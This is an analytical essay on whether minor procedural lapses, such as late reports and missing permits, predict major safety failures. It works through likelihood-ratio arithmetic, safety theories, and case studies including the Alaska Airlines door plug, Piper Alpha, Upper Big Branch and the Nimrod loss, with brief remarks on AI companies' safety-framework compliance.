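# Do small procedural lapses predict serious safety failures?

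## What a procedural lapse is and what it would mean for one to predict a failure

Organizations that do dangerous work, such as oil refineries, trucking firms and the companies that train the most capable AI models, have many small duties under the law or their own published policies, including filing reports, logging inspections, meeting deadlines and completing checklists. Most of them miss one now and then, and usually nothing happens. Safety regulators would like to know whether organizations that miss more of these duties are also more likely to kill someone, lose a plant or lose control of something dangerous, and some regulators already act as though they are.

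An engineer at a chemical plant might send the monthly inspection report to the regulator three days late. A technician there might finish a repair and leave a safety valve shut, so that gas can't escape if pressure builds up in the vessel. Both would be breaking a rule, but the shut valve immediately makes an explosion more likely, so an overseer has reason to have it opened whether or not the lapse predicts anything. The late report changes nothing inside the plant, so the overseer has to ask whether it is a sign of anything else.

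The late report is a procedural lapse. A procedural lapse is a failure, harmless by itself, to carry out a small required step, such as filing a report, keeping a record, doing a check or meeting a deadline. The late report is also a paperwork lapse, because it concerns only documents. Other procedural lapses concern an activity, such as a fire drill that nobody ran. The shut valve is a substantive violation, a breach that itself makes harm more likely, like speeding or disabling a gas alarm. An overseer wants to foresee a serious failure, meaning a death, a major accident, a collapse or a large loss of control.

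An overdue equipment test is an intermediate case. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins points out in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) that a plant can fall behind on its testing while all its equipment works, and that another plant can test on time and find that many items fail. A missed test leaves the equipment as it was, but the plant loses a chance to find a fault.

AI companies have the same borderline cases. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public log of changes to its safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. In October 2024 the company listed where it had fallen short in the first year. It had finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline, which is a procedural lapse. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's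 full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Weak tests can understate what a model can do, so this omission is closer to a substantive violation. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case and said the extra three days had improved the tests.

Regulators also mix the categories. The US truck-safety agency rates trucking firms under eCFR's *Safety Fitness Procedures*, which lists failure to keep accident registers alongside unsafe vehicles and fatigued drivers as risks that a firm must control. The agency treats violations well above the norm for similar firms as strong evidence of poor management controls. In an appendix to the same rules, in the CFR (2011), it states that patterns of breaking its "critical" regulations are "quantitatively linked" to inadequate controls and usually to above-average accident rates. But its example of a critical regulation is the one against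 letting a truck driver drive for more than 11 hours, and tired drivers are more likely to crash. If a set of violations includes overlong driving, its link with accidents shows very little about whether failure to keep an accident register predicts them.

### Forgotten steps and skipped ones

Safety specialists use some of these words differently. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides human failures into errors, which are unintended, and violations, which are deliberate. Its errors include slips (pressing the wrong button), lapses (forgetting a step in a procedure) and mistakes (doing the wrong thing in the belief that it is right). Here, both procedural lapses and substantive violations can be deliberate or unintended. An engineer who forgets the monthly report and one who decides that it can wait have both committed a procedural lapse.

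Intention may still matter for prediction, because the two engineers probably work under different conditions. Forgetting a form suggests distraction or overload. Skipping one on purpose suggests that people think the rule is pointless or that following it would stop them from getting the job done. The psychologist James Reason puts much of the blame for deliberate rule-breaking on the rules and the workplace (Reason, in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*). British Rail, for instance, banned shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. But sometimes the coupling was too short to reach unless the buffers were squeezed, and the only immediate way to join the wagons was to stand between them. Reason also counts some rule-breaking as correct. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, most of those who obeyed the instruction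 to gather in the galley area died, while a group of divers who ignored it and climbed down to the bottom of the platform survived.

*When Good Workers Ignore the Rules* (Francescutti, Barrett and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 205 workers at one large organization in Alberta, fits Reason's account. In the survey, 44% thought some rules were impossible to follow and 47% sometimes lacked the time to do the job by all the rules, while only 15% said they sometimes did not know why they had to follow rules. The respondents were volunteers at a single employer, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. An overseer can rarely tell from a filing record why a report is missing, because a forgotten report and a deliberately skipped one leave the same gap.

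### Leading and lagging indicators

Many safety managers would call a count of late reports a "leading indicator". In HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants, leading indicators come from routine checks that key activities are happening as they should, and lagging indicators come from incidents that expose a failed safeguard. The distinction is not always clear. Hopkins found three sorts of measure in the guide: the share of alarm tests completed on schedule, the share of alarms that fail in testing, and the number of alarms that fail in use. The share that fail in testing is a leading indicator under the guide's formal definition, but a lagging indicator under its other description, which defines lagging indicators as measures of outcomes.

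Hopkins concluded that the labels hardly matter. He thought failures in use were the best guide to safety, since each one brings the plant closer to a major accident. He would move upstream to measures of activity only as far as necessary to find events frequent enough to count. Some move upstream is unavoidable, because although a regulator can work out a death rate for a whole industry, a single site may go many years without a death, and its managers cannot learn much from a count that stays at zero. Late reports are about as far upstream from an accident as a measure can be.

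Safety bodies also disagree on whether "leading" implies "predictive". The Campbell Institute, an American workplace-safety organization, defines leading indicators as "proactive, preventive and predictive measures", while the safety centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) warns that leading metrics are "not predictive of the future". A leading indicator should be something measured now that carries information about future failures, and only evidence can show whether late reports qualify.

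### Correlation, cause and usefulness

The claim that small lapses predict disasters can mean any of three things. It can mean that lapses are correlated with later failures, so organizations with more lapses tend to have more failures. It can mean that lapses cause failures, so reducing lapses would reduce failures. Or it can mean that knowing about lapses helps an overseer make better decisions, such as where to send inspectors.

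Lapses and failures can be correlated without one causing the other when they have a common cause, such as weak management or time pressure. An understaffed refinery may file paperwork late and also put off repairs, and forcing it to file on time would not get the repairs done. A lapse can also cause a failure, even though it does no harm by itself. If one crew takes a pump apart and does not log it, the next crew may try to start the pump.

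Procedural lapses can be useful for predicting failures even if they don't cause them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* that an important class of policy decisions needs prediction and not causal inference. They compare a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing brings rain, while the second only needs to know whether rain is likely. Similarly, a regulator who inspects late filers first only needs lateness to predict explosions. A regulator who fines late filers to reduce explosions is relying on lateness to cause them, and if a common cause explains the whole correlation, getting firms to file on time will not help. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend clinical risk models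 on similar grounds, since the models estimate a patient's probability of an outcome from factors that may or may not cause it.

Correlation does not guarantee usefulness either. A pattern found in old data must also hold for organizations whose outcomes are not yet known, and researchers often skip that test. Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) describes a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals. Only 52 were empirical papers with predictive claims, and only seven of those had properly built or tested a predictive model. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* cites a similar finding about sports science, where the vast majority of studies that claimed to predict injury, talent or performance had analysed only association. A signal must also add to what the overseer already knows. A regulator with good figures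 on a plant's alarm failures might learn nothing more from the plant's late reports. Acting on a signal can also have drawbacks. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that even an accurate medical model can do harm once doctors base treatment on it.

### How much a lapse should change an overseer's estimate

Two numbers determine how worried an overseer should be about a lapse. The base rate is how often serious failures happen among all organizations in the group. The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a lapse is among organizations that later fail as among those that do not.

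Doctors use the same arithmetic to read test results. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives the example of a blood-sugar test that comes out positive for 60% of people with diabetes and 5% of healthy people, so its likelihood ratio is 12. If 10% of the population has diabetes, the odds that a person has it are 1 to 9 before the test. Multiplying by 12 gives odds of 12 to 9, so a person with a positive result has a 57% chance of having diabetes.

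In a hypothetical industry of 1,000 operators, 2% have a serious failure in a given year. Of the operators that fail, 60% had a procedural lapse beforehand, as did 30% of the rest.

| | Fail | Do not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 12 | 294 | 306 |
| No lapse | 8 | 686 | 694 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. The starting odds of failure are 1 to 49. A lapse doubles them to 2 to 49, a probability of 3.9%, which matches the 12 failures among the 306 operators with a lapse. Of the 694 operators without a lapse, 8 fail, or 1.2%. An operator with a lapse is therefore about 3.4 times as likely to fail as one without. Yet 96% of the operators with a lapse do not fail, and 8 of the 20 failures happen at operators without one.

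*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough scale on which a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 means a minimal increase in probability, one between 2 and 5 a small increase, and one above 10 a large and often conclusive increase. A ratio above 10 is less conclusive for rare disasters than for common diseases. If lapses in the invented industry had the blood-sugar test's ratio of 12, a flagged operator would have only about a 20% chance of failing. The ratio would have to exceed 49 before failure became more likely than not.

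The table also leaves out exposure, which is the amount of activity, such as hours worked or miles driven, during which accidents and lapses can occur. A firm with 500 trucks will have more crashes than a firm with five, and it will also lose more forms. If the 306 operators with lapses did 3.4 times as much work on average as the others, size alone could explain the whole difference in failure rates. This is why the eCFR rules for rating trucking firms include accidents per million miles among their factors.

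### Which evidence fills in which part of the table

Accident investigations cover only the operators that failed. Investigators can trace how a missed step contributed to a disaster, and they nearly always find that something was amiss beforehand. Hopkins, citing Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), writes that warning signs come before virtually every major accident. But an investigator who found lapses at 12 of the 20 failed operators would not know about the 294 operators that had lapses and did not fail.

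Inspection records cover both columns, so they can establish a correlation. Researchers can allow for exposure if they have figures for miles or hours, but many of these records lump paperwork together with dangerous conduct. Filing records, and inspection studies that count paperwork faults separately, can test whether paperwork lapses are predictive by themselves. The best evidence for the causal claim is an experiment in which researchers change how people follow a procedure and compare the results. Observers of ordinary work can find out how common lapses are on days when nothing goes wrong, which is the 30% in the invented example. The record of AI companies' safety commitments can show which commitments a company missed and whether an incident came afterwards, but there are too few companies to give a dependable likelihood ratio.

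## Why a small lapse might, or might not, reveal a larger problem

If plants that file late also explode more often, the simplest explanation is a common cause such as bad management, which can delay both paperwork and repairs.

A shared cause, such as bad management, usually produces a weaker link between lapses and failures than people expect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 operators are badly run. Half of these miss a small duty in a given year, and 4% have a serious failure. Of the 800 well-run operators, a quarter miss a small duty and 1.5% have a serious failure. Bad management doubles the rate of lapses and nearly triples the rate of failures. Yet if it is the only link between them, 7 of the 300 operators with a lapse fail (2.3%), compared with 13 of the 700 without one (1.9%). The likelihood ratio is about 1.2. For bad management alone to produce a ratio of 2, the two groups would have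 to differ much more. For instance, about 90% of the badly run operators would have to miss a duty, against 16% of the others, and they would have to be six times as likely to fail.

Several lapses are more informative than one, provided they share no cause other than bad management. In this example, an operator that misses three unrelated duties has a two-in-three chance of being badly run, and its chance of failing rises to about 3.2%. That chance can't exceed 4%, however many duties the operator misses, because badly run operators fail at that rate.

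### Normalization of deviance

A lapse might also be an early stage of a worsening problem. Departures from a rule can come to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed, a process called normalization of deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying NASA's decisions before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) describes how the process worked there.

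Engineers found damage to the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets that the design did not allow for. They analysed it as a possible danger, judged it tolerable because a second seal would back up the first, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew and came back. At later reviews the engineers started from what they had already accepted, so slightly worse damage looked like a small step. Vaughan puts most weight on the first acceptance, because it set the precedent for all the others. Each decision looked routine to the people making it, and they did not notice that the decisions were all moving towards accepting worse damage.

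The warnings the engineers received were easy to misread. Some were mixed, such as when several flights without damage followed one with damage. Others were weak, because the damage had occurred in conditions that seemed unlikely to return. Eventually the damage became routine, and the engineers took its regularity as a sign that they understood it.

The same thing could happen with small duties. Plant managers who file an inspection report three days late and hear nothing may come to treat three days late as on time, and later a week. The habit might also spread from the report to the inspection itself, but that is an extra assumption. Vaughan describes one group of engineers widening one limit, which doesn't show that tolerance for one kind of departure spreads to others.

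Vaughan's work poses a bigger difficulty for anyone who cites it in support of counting lapses. Vaughan went through the original records and concluded that the managers had "abided by every NASA launch decision rule", both in the preceding years and on the eve of the launch, although the presidential commission on the accident had blamed them for repeatedly violating safety rules. The deviance was in the hardware, which did not perform as designed. On this account, an overseer who counted skipped steps in the launch procedure would have found none. In *System Effects*, Vaughan finds the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later.

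Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, extend the argument to the companies that build the most capable AI models. They think a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, partly because it defines, runs and enforces the tests that should constrain it. They admit that their evidence can be read another way, because a company that revises its safety framework may have learned something rather than normalized a risk. They suggest using timing to distinguish the two, since revisions that follow new safety findings point to learning and those that follow competitive events point to normalization.

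### Drift under cost pressure

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains drift by the ordinary pressures of work. He pictures a workplace as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the firm goes broke, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Inside the space, people constantly vary how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen compares these variations to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push toward lower cost and workers look for less effort, and both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them up.

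Lapses are especially easy to miss in plants with several layers of protection, because when a crew neglects one safeguard, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. How close that crew is to an accident then depends on what other crews have neglected, which it can't see. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to people in ship design, harbour design, cargo, passenger management, scheduling and operations, each trying to save money in their own department.

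On this account, lapses should become more common as a firm drifts toward the boundary. A rise in lapses at one firm, particularly after cost cuts, should therefore be more informative than a difference in lapses between two firms. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but it can't show that real firms behave this way, because the model was built from Rasmussen's description.

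Rasmussen also gave a reason to ignore single lapses. He thought people practically never follow rules to the letter. Civil servants can strike by working to rule, and even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, often sensibly given their workload. It is therefore easy to find someone who broke a formal rule after an accident. If nearly all safe operators have lapses as well, the likelihood ratio can't be much above 1, even if investigators find a lapse after every accident.

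### Layers of defence

James Reason, who blamed much rule-breaking on the rules themselves, also proposed the best-known model of how accidents get past safeguards. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the safeguards as a series of barriers, like slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open and close. Harm occurs when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains that Reason called errors and violations by frontline workers "active failures", and weaknesses such as poor management decisions or flawed design "latent failures".

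A lapse that disables a safeguard makes an accident more likely, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. If a plant has three independent safeguards and each is out of action 10% of the time, all three are out together 0.1% of the time. If one is already out, that rises tenfold to 1%. Leaving a gas alarm switched off raises the risk in this way. A late report normally doesn't, unless someone was relying on it to catch a fault, such as a regulator who would have noticed from it that a valve test was overdue.

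A hole in one barrier is evidence of holes in the others if a latent failure, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, weakens several barriers at once. The link is again due to a common cause. If holes open at random and independently, finding one does not make others more likely.

### Heinrich's triangle

Around 1930 the American insurance investigator H. W. Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew the ratio as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the incidents at the base would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion. A late report would belong in an even wider layer below the base.

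Heinrich's ratio alone doesn't show that reducing small incidents prevents large ones. That happens only if they share causes. An office might have 300 paper cuts for every electric shock, but preventing the cuts would not fix the wiring. Some of Heinrich's defenders say he never claimed otherwise. A reader commenting on *Why minor accidents DON'T predict major ones*, an article in the British safety magazine SHP, argued that Heinrich had reported only a relationship between the numbers, which others turned into a prediction.

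*Serious Injuries & Fatalities* (Manuele, 2008) uses US insurance data to argue against a fixed ratio between minor and serious injuries. Between 1999 and 2003, the frequency of workers' compensation claims under $2,000 fell 34%, while the frequency of claims over $50,000 fell only 7%. Claims of intermediate size fell by amounts in between. If the ratio were fixed, all of them would have fallen by the same percentage. In government figures, which fit the same pattern, the share of lost-time injuries and illnesses that led to absences of 31 days or more rose from 17.9% in 1995 to 24.3% in 2006, although Manuele warns that this doesn't mean the number of long absences rose.

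These data are strong evidence against a fixed ratio, but they don't rule out a looser connection. Costly claims did fall slightly, and some of the drop in cheap claims could be due to unreported injuries. National totals also can't show whether workplaces with more minor injuries have more major ones, which would require comparing workplaces.

Manuele also argues that data on frequent minor injuries miss the causes of the rare severe ones. After analysing more than 1,200 investigation reports, he concluded that many serious injuries happen during unusual work, when normal operations break down, or near sources of high energy. He makes an exception for minor incidents that involve high energy, such as powered vehicles or live electricity, which may well be warnings. However, the reports are weak evidence. Manuele himself called their average quality "abysmal" because investigators often stopped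 once they had found a worker's error.

Hopkins points out that most workplace injuries come from hazards such as trips and falls, so a plant's injury rate mainly measures how well it prevents them. He found that the Longford gas plant in Australia, which exploded in 1998, had an impeccable injury rate but managed its major hazards poorly. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, several major accidents, especially those at the Grangemouth and Texas City refineries, revealed that companies were confusing injury prevention with the control of major hazards.

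A missed handrail inspection and a missed relief-valve test are both procedural lapses, but only the valve test has anything to do with explosions. An overseer who counts them together would make any link between missed valve tests and explosions harder to detect.

### Good records and dangerous work

A filing record can reveal how a plant is run only if the people who keep the records are in touch with the people who do the work. Organizational sociologists use the word "decoupling" for cases where formal procedures don't match actual work. A company may keep up its procedures mainly to satisfy regulators, insurers and customers, while its crews work by other rules. Its compliance office can then file every report on time even if the plant is falling apart. A careful crew may also run a safe plant but keep terrible records. In both cases the record reflects only how well the paperwork is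 done, so lapses would have no link with failures.

Inspections don't necessarily close the gap. An inspector with one day on site can check signatures much faster than welds, so the company has a reason to focus on getting the signatures right. NASA held a four-level review before each launch that was open to all and designed to be adversarial. But the reviewers depended on the project teams for information, so they ratified the teams' conclusions. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the organization's structure kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was, even though nobody tried to conceal it.

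Organizations with fewer lapses could even be in more danger, because paperwork takes time away from other work and a complete file can make people feel safer than they are. Vaughan found signs of both at NASA. As launches became more frequent, managers and engineers worked evenings and weekends to keep up with the paperwork. They also came to believe that if they had followed every procedure, they had done everything they could for safety.

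The safety writer Sidney Dekker argues that paperwork has grown without making work safer. An SHP article summarizing his approach says that serious injury and death rates have largely levelled off in many industries despite a vast expansion of compliance work. It says this work takes an average of eight weeks per employee per year, but gives no source. Manuele's figures do show the decline in deaths slowing in the United States, where the workplace death rate fell by nearly half between 1991 and 2001, then only from 4.3 to 3.9 per 100,000 workers by 2006. But a plateau can't show that paperwork is useless, because deaths might have risen without it.

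### Indicators built on assumptions

Leveson (2015), an engineer at MIT, argues in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* that decades of searching for general warning signs have produced little. NASA was collecting 600 measures a month just before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the loss. Leveson proposes starting from the assumptions that make a particular system safe. In this approach, a leading indicator is a warning sign that one of those assumptions has failed or is becoming dangerously weak.

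Engineers first analyze how the system could cause harm and what its designers assumed would prevent it. They then try to keep each assumption true, for example by designing a safety step so that operators can't easily skip it. They also prepare for assumptions to fail and decide in advance which future changes should trigger a review. During operation, managers check whether the assumptions still hold. Each warning indicator must be tied to an assumption and to an action that someone will take if the warning appears.

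The chemical plant at Bhopal in India, which released a deadly gas in 1984, had the kind of problem that Leveson wants to catch. The plant's safety depended on refrigeration to keep a chemical cool and an alarm to warn of rising temperatures. Someone turned the refrigeration off, probably to save money, and the plant raised the alarm's threshold to match, which removed the early warning. An audit two years before the release had listed many other faults, but nobody made sure that the plant fixed them. None of this would have stood out in a general count of late forms.

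Leveson would choose which assumptions to monitor by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She would not estimate how likely that is, because she distrusts such estimates. Boeing, for instance, had assumed that a lithium-ion battery problem on its 787 would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. However, many assumptions could fail, so the list may become very long, and managers still have to decide what to check and how often.

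An outside regulator who sees only that a report came in late can't tell whether any safeguard depended on it. If Leveson is right, a few specific lapses should predict failures well, but the total number of lapses should predict them badly.

### The brown M&M test

Around 1980, the rock band Van Halen's contract rider, which listed everything a concert venue had to supply, famously asked for M&M's with the brown ones removed. The band supposedly planted this small requirement to expose larger mistakes. Smithsonian magazine's *Why Did Van Halen Demand Concert Venues Remove Brown M&M's* quotes singer David Lee Roth's explanation from his 1997 autobiography. The band travelled with nine trucks of equipment when three was normal, and some venues had floors or girders too weak to carry it. If Roth found a brown M&M backstage, he concluded that the venue had not read the contract, and he had the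 whole production checked. The drummer gives the same reason in a memoir, according to Bob FM's *Alex Van Halen Confirms Why Rider Included the Brown M&M's Clause*, and asks, "what other corners are being cut?"

The M&M test can work only if the people who handle the sweets have something in common with the people who handle the girders. Dale, in *Myth-busting the Van Halen brown M&M Story*, doubts that they do. Dale worked on stage crews for years and saw only the three or four pages of each rider that concerned staging, while caterers dealt with the food. In the 53-page rider that MusicRadar describes, the M&M clause appears under "Munchies", although Roth remembered it hidden among the technical requirements, where a stage crew would have come across it.

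The check also has to happen early enough to prevent harm. Dale points out that a road crew starts hanging heavy lights in the morning, hours before the singer arrives to check the snacks.

A small test also reveals less once people know about it. By the summer of 1980, newspapers had made a running joke of Van Halen's contract clause banning brown M&M's, and venues gave interviews about picking them out. A venue that had heard the joke could remove the brown M&M's without reading anything in the contract about floor loads. Smithsonian magazine concludes that the clause was really marketing.

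Finally, the test works only if a failure means that nobody read the contract, and a show in Pueblo, Colorado, in March 1980 suggests that a failure could mean something else. Roth found brown M&M's there, and the stage damaged the floor of the university gym. In Roth's version, which Snopes quotes, the university had not looked at the weight requirements. But Matthew (2010), in *3/30/1980*, reports that the student stage crew had put plywood pads under the legs of the stage, and that they had noticed the M&M's clause, laughed at it and passed it to the caterer, which refused to comply. The caterer's refusal was no evidence of how carefully the crew had read its own pages, yet Pueblo would count as a success for the test because the brown M&M's and the damaged floor occurred together. The band Kansas had a better test. Its rider asked for ice cream cones, but a venue could pass just by mentioning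 the request, so one that was unwilling to supply them could still show that it had read the page.

Regulatory filing deadlines resemble the M&M clause after it became famous. Every firm knows about them, and a firm can meet them all by having one clerk track them, so a perfect filing record is weak evidence of safety. A missed deadline may be more informative, but only if the overseer can rule out explanations such as a clerk's illness or a deliberate refusal to file.

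### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Predicted link between lapses and failures | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Positive, but often weak for a single lapse | Badly run operators miss small duties no more often than well-run ones |
| Normalization of deviance | Positive if tolerance spreads between rules; none if people follow every rule while accepting more risk | Departures that people tolerate stay the same size for years |
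| Drift under cost pressure | Positive, mainly for a rise in lapses at one firm | Safeguards stay in good order through years of cost-cutting |
| Layers of defence | Positive if the lapse weakens a safeguard | Plants with safeguards out of action have no more accidents than others |
| Heinrich's triangle | Positive and proportional | Minor incidents fall much faster than serious ones |
| Separate hazards (Hopkins) | Positive only when the lapse and the failure involve the same hazard | Rates of trips and falls predict explosions |
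| Decoupling | None | Plants with better records also have better-maintained equipment |
| Paperwork as burden or false comfort | Negative | Firms that cut paperwork become no safer |
| Broken assumptions (Leveson) | Positive only for lapses that undermine a safety assumption | A count of all lapses predicts failures as well as a targeted list |

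## What accident investigations found

Most accounts of a small lapse preceding a disaster come from official accident reports. Investigators can examine wreckage, read employees' messages and question everyone from mechanics to directors, and they often find that somebody skipped a form or a check. The skipped step sometimes helped cause the accident, but in other cases it was only a symptom of careless management. Some organizations have also had disasters while their paperwork looked fine.

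### The door plug with no removal record

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a new Boeing 737 MAX 9 as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening in the fuselage that can also hold an emergency exit. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upward and coming free. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that all four bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane.

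Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier could replace five faulty rivets next to it. They had to remove the bolts to open it. Boeing's rules required a "removal record" whenever someone disturbed a part that had already passed inspection, but nobody made one. The record cancels the earlier approval, lists the steps for putting the part back, and specifies which steps an inspector must sign off.

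On 17 September, the log that Boeing used to track the rivet problem included a reminder that any removal had to be "written first". By the next morning someone had opened the plug without this record. On the evening of 19 September someone closed it without the bolts, and a photograph that Boeing employees exchanged by text at about 6.39 p.m. shows hardware missing from three places. A day later an inspector approved the paperwork for the rivet repair after checking that each listed step had a signature. She did not look at the plane, where wall panels already hid the plug. Over the following flights the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch until it came off, three and a half months after the lapse.

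The missing record contributed to the accident. A mechanic could have put the bolts back without any paperwork, but nobody on duty that evening was trained to close a plug. Boeing relied on the record to catch this mistake, and without it the workers had no list of steps to follow and no inspector had a reason to check the work.

Nobody who gave the NTSB a statement said they knew who had opened the plug or why there was no record. But Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew that removal records were a problem. The instruction on when to make a removal record was more than 50 pages long, with more pages on exceptions than on the rule. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. The instruction came up in 16 compliance cases from 2018 to 2023, of which Boeing disclosed nine and the FAA raised seven. The FAA accepted Boeing's remedy each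 time, but workers kept removing parts without records.

An overseer could therefore have acted on the history of the problem, but not on this lapse, which was discovered only after the accident. The NTSB treats the earlier cases as precursors and cites Heinrich's ratio. The ratio is weak support because Heinrich counted accidents and injuries, not missing forms. A much better argument is that without a removal record, inspectors don't do the inspection that would find missing bolts.

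### Permits on Piper Alpha

On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, the fatal lapse occurred only hours before the disaster. Crews used permits to work, forms meant to show the control room which equipment was out of service. On 6 July 1988, one permit covered a pump awaiting repair, and another covered the pump's relief valve, which a crew had removed for testing and replaced with a loosely fitted metal blank.

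The valve job was unfinished at the end of the shift. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarizes the public inquiry's findings, the supervisor suspended the permit and returned it without telling the operators the job's status. Nobody mentioned the valve at the shift handover or recorded it in the control room log, and neither permit referred to the other. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, add that the safety office filed suspended permits by trade rather than location, so even an operator who checked them might have missed the one for the valve.

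At about 9.45 p.m. the platform's other pump stopped. The operators knew about the planned pump repair but not about the valve, and they apparently started the spare. Light hydrocarbons leaked past the blank and exploded. As little as 30 kg may have escaped, but the explosion ruptured other lines, and the fires that followed killed 167 people.

The crew's failure to pass on the permit contributed to the accident and was typical of the platform. Permits often lacked signatures and gas test results, and operations staff often closed them without visiting the job. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, found that the permit system was run "routinely in a casual and unsafe manner".

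Managers had already had a clear warning. On 7 September 1987, ten months before the disaster, a rigger died on the platform after a night shift improvised part of a lifting job without the extra permit it needed. The day shift had not passed on enough information. Occidental, the company that ran the platform, pleaded guilty over the death. When the inquiry's report came out, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that the permit system had broken down in that accident too (Hansard, 1990). A senior technician also raised concerns about permits at a head office meeting in 1988. But the safety operator who monitored the system reported no problems, and managers took that to mean there were none.

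The rigger's death was much stronger evidence of danger than even a large number of missing signatures, because it showed that bad permits could kill someone on that platform. An overseer who knew about the death could recognize the danger without a theory linking paperwork to disasters.

Other lapses on Piper Alpha had nothing to do with the leak. The platform was supposed to hold an evacuation drill every week, but in one six-month period it recorded only 13, about half the required number. The missed drills may have made the escape worse, but they did not cause the explosion. They could at most have helped predict it, as a sign of the management that also tolerated bad permits. The bad permits don't explain why a small leak destroyed the platform. In the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018), a workshop speaker named Rae traces part of the answer to an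 earlier design change. The platform's owners had added gas compression equipment and assumed that the existing firewall would still be enough, a problem that even a perfect set of permits would not have revealed.

### Two sets of books at Upper Big Branch

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. It was the largest US coal mine disaster in 40 years, according to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). MSHA found that the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had kept two sets of records in the days before the explosion. Hazards appeared in the company's production and maintenance reports but were missing from the examination books it had to show inspectors (Government Executive, *Mine safety agency offers self-criticism in probe of 2010 disaster*, 2011).

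Keeping two books was legal, but leaving known hazards out of the official one was a violation. An MSHA official cited three dates when that had happened, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA*. In one case, the production report showed that a mining machine had stopped because of ventilation trouble and a potentially explosive build-up of methane, but the inspection report for that shift showed no gas problem. Bobbie Pauley, a miner whose fiancé died in the explosion, told the Associated Press (2011): "You put in an inspection report what you wanted the inspectors to see."

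Unlike a forgotten form, these omissions kept the regulator from learning about hazards that the people who wrote the books knew about. They also concerned the hazard that later killed people. The explosion probably began when a cutting machine ignited a small amount of methane, according to Power Magazine's *Feds*, which also reports evidence that intimidation led miners to ignore hazards. Still, the omissions did not release the methane. If inspectors had read about earlier methane, they might have forced Massey to fix the ventilation, or they might have ordered a repair that didn't last. *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), the report of an independent panel set up by the state's governor, put the blame more broadly and called the explosion "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices".

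An overseer relying on the official books would have been misled. A mine that honestly logs every methane stoppage looks worse on paper than one that logs none, so a count of recorded hazards could rank the dangerous mine as safer. The regulator's power to act against mines with a pattern of violations also depends on someone finding the violations.

### A safety case that nobody had read

After Piper Alpha, the British government accepted Cullen's recommendation that every offshore operator prepare a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe to operate. In 2002 Britain's armed forces began to require safety cases for their aircraft as well. One covered the Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane that had been flying since 1969.

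On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had met a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage, which had no system to put out a fire. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards in the safety case "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed the plane was in both groups.

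At handover meetings in 2004, about two years before the fire, BAE gave its customer the impression that its work on the Nimrod safety case was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod did not read them carefully, and later labelled the fire hazard "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrods' home base helped prepare the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

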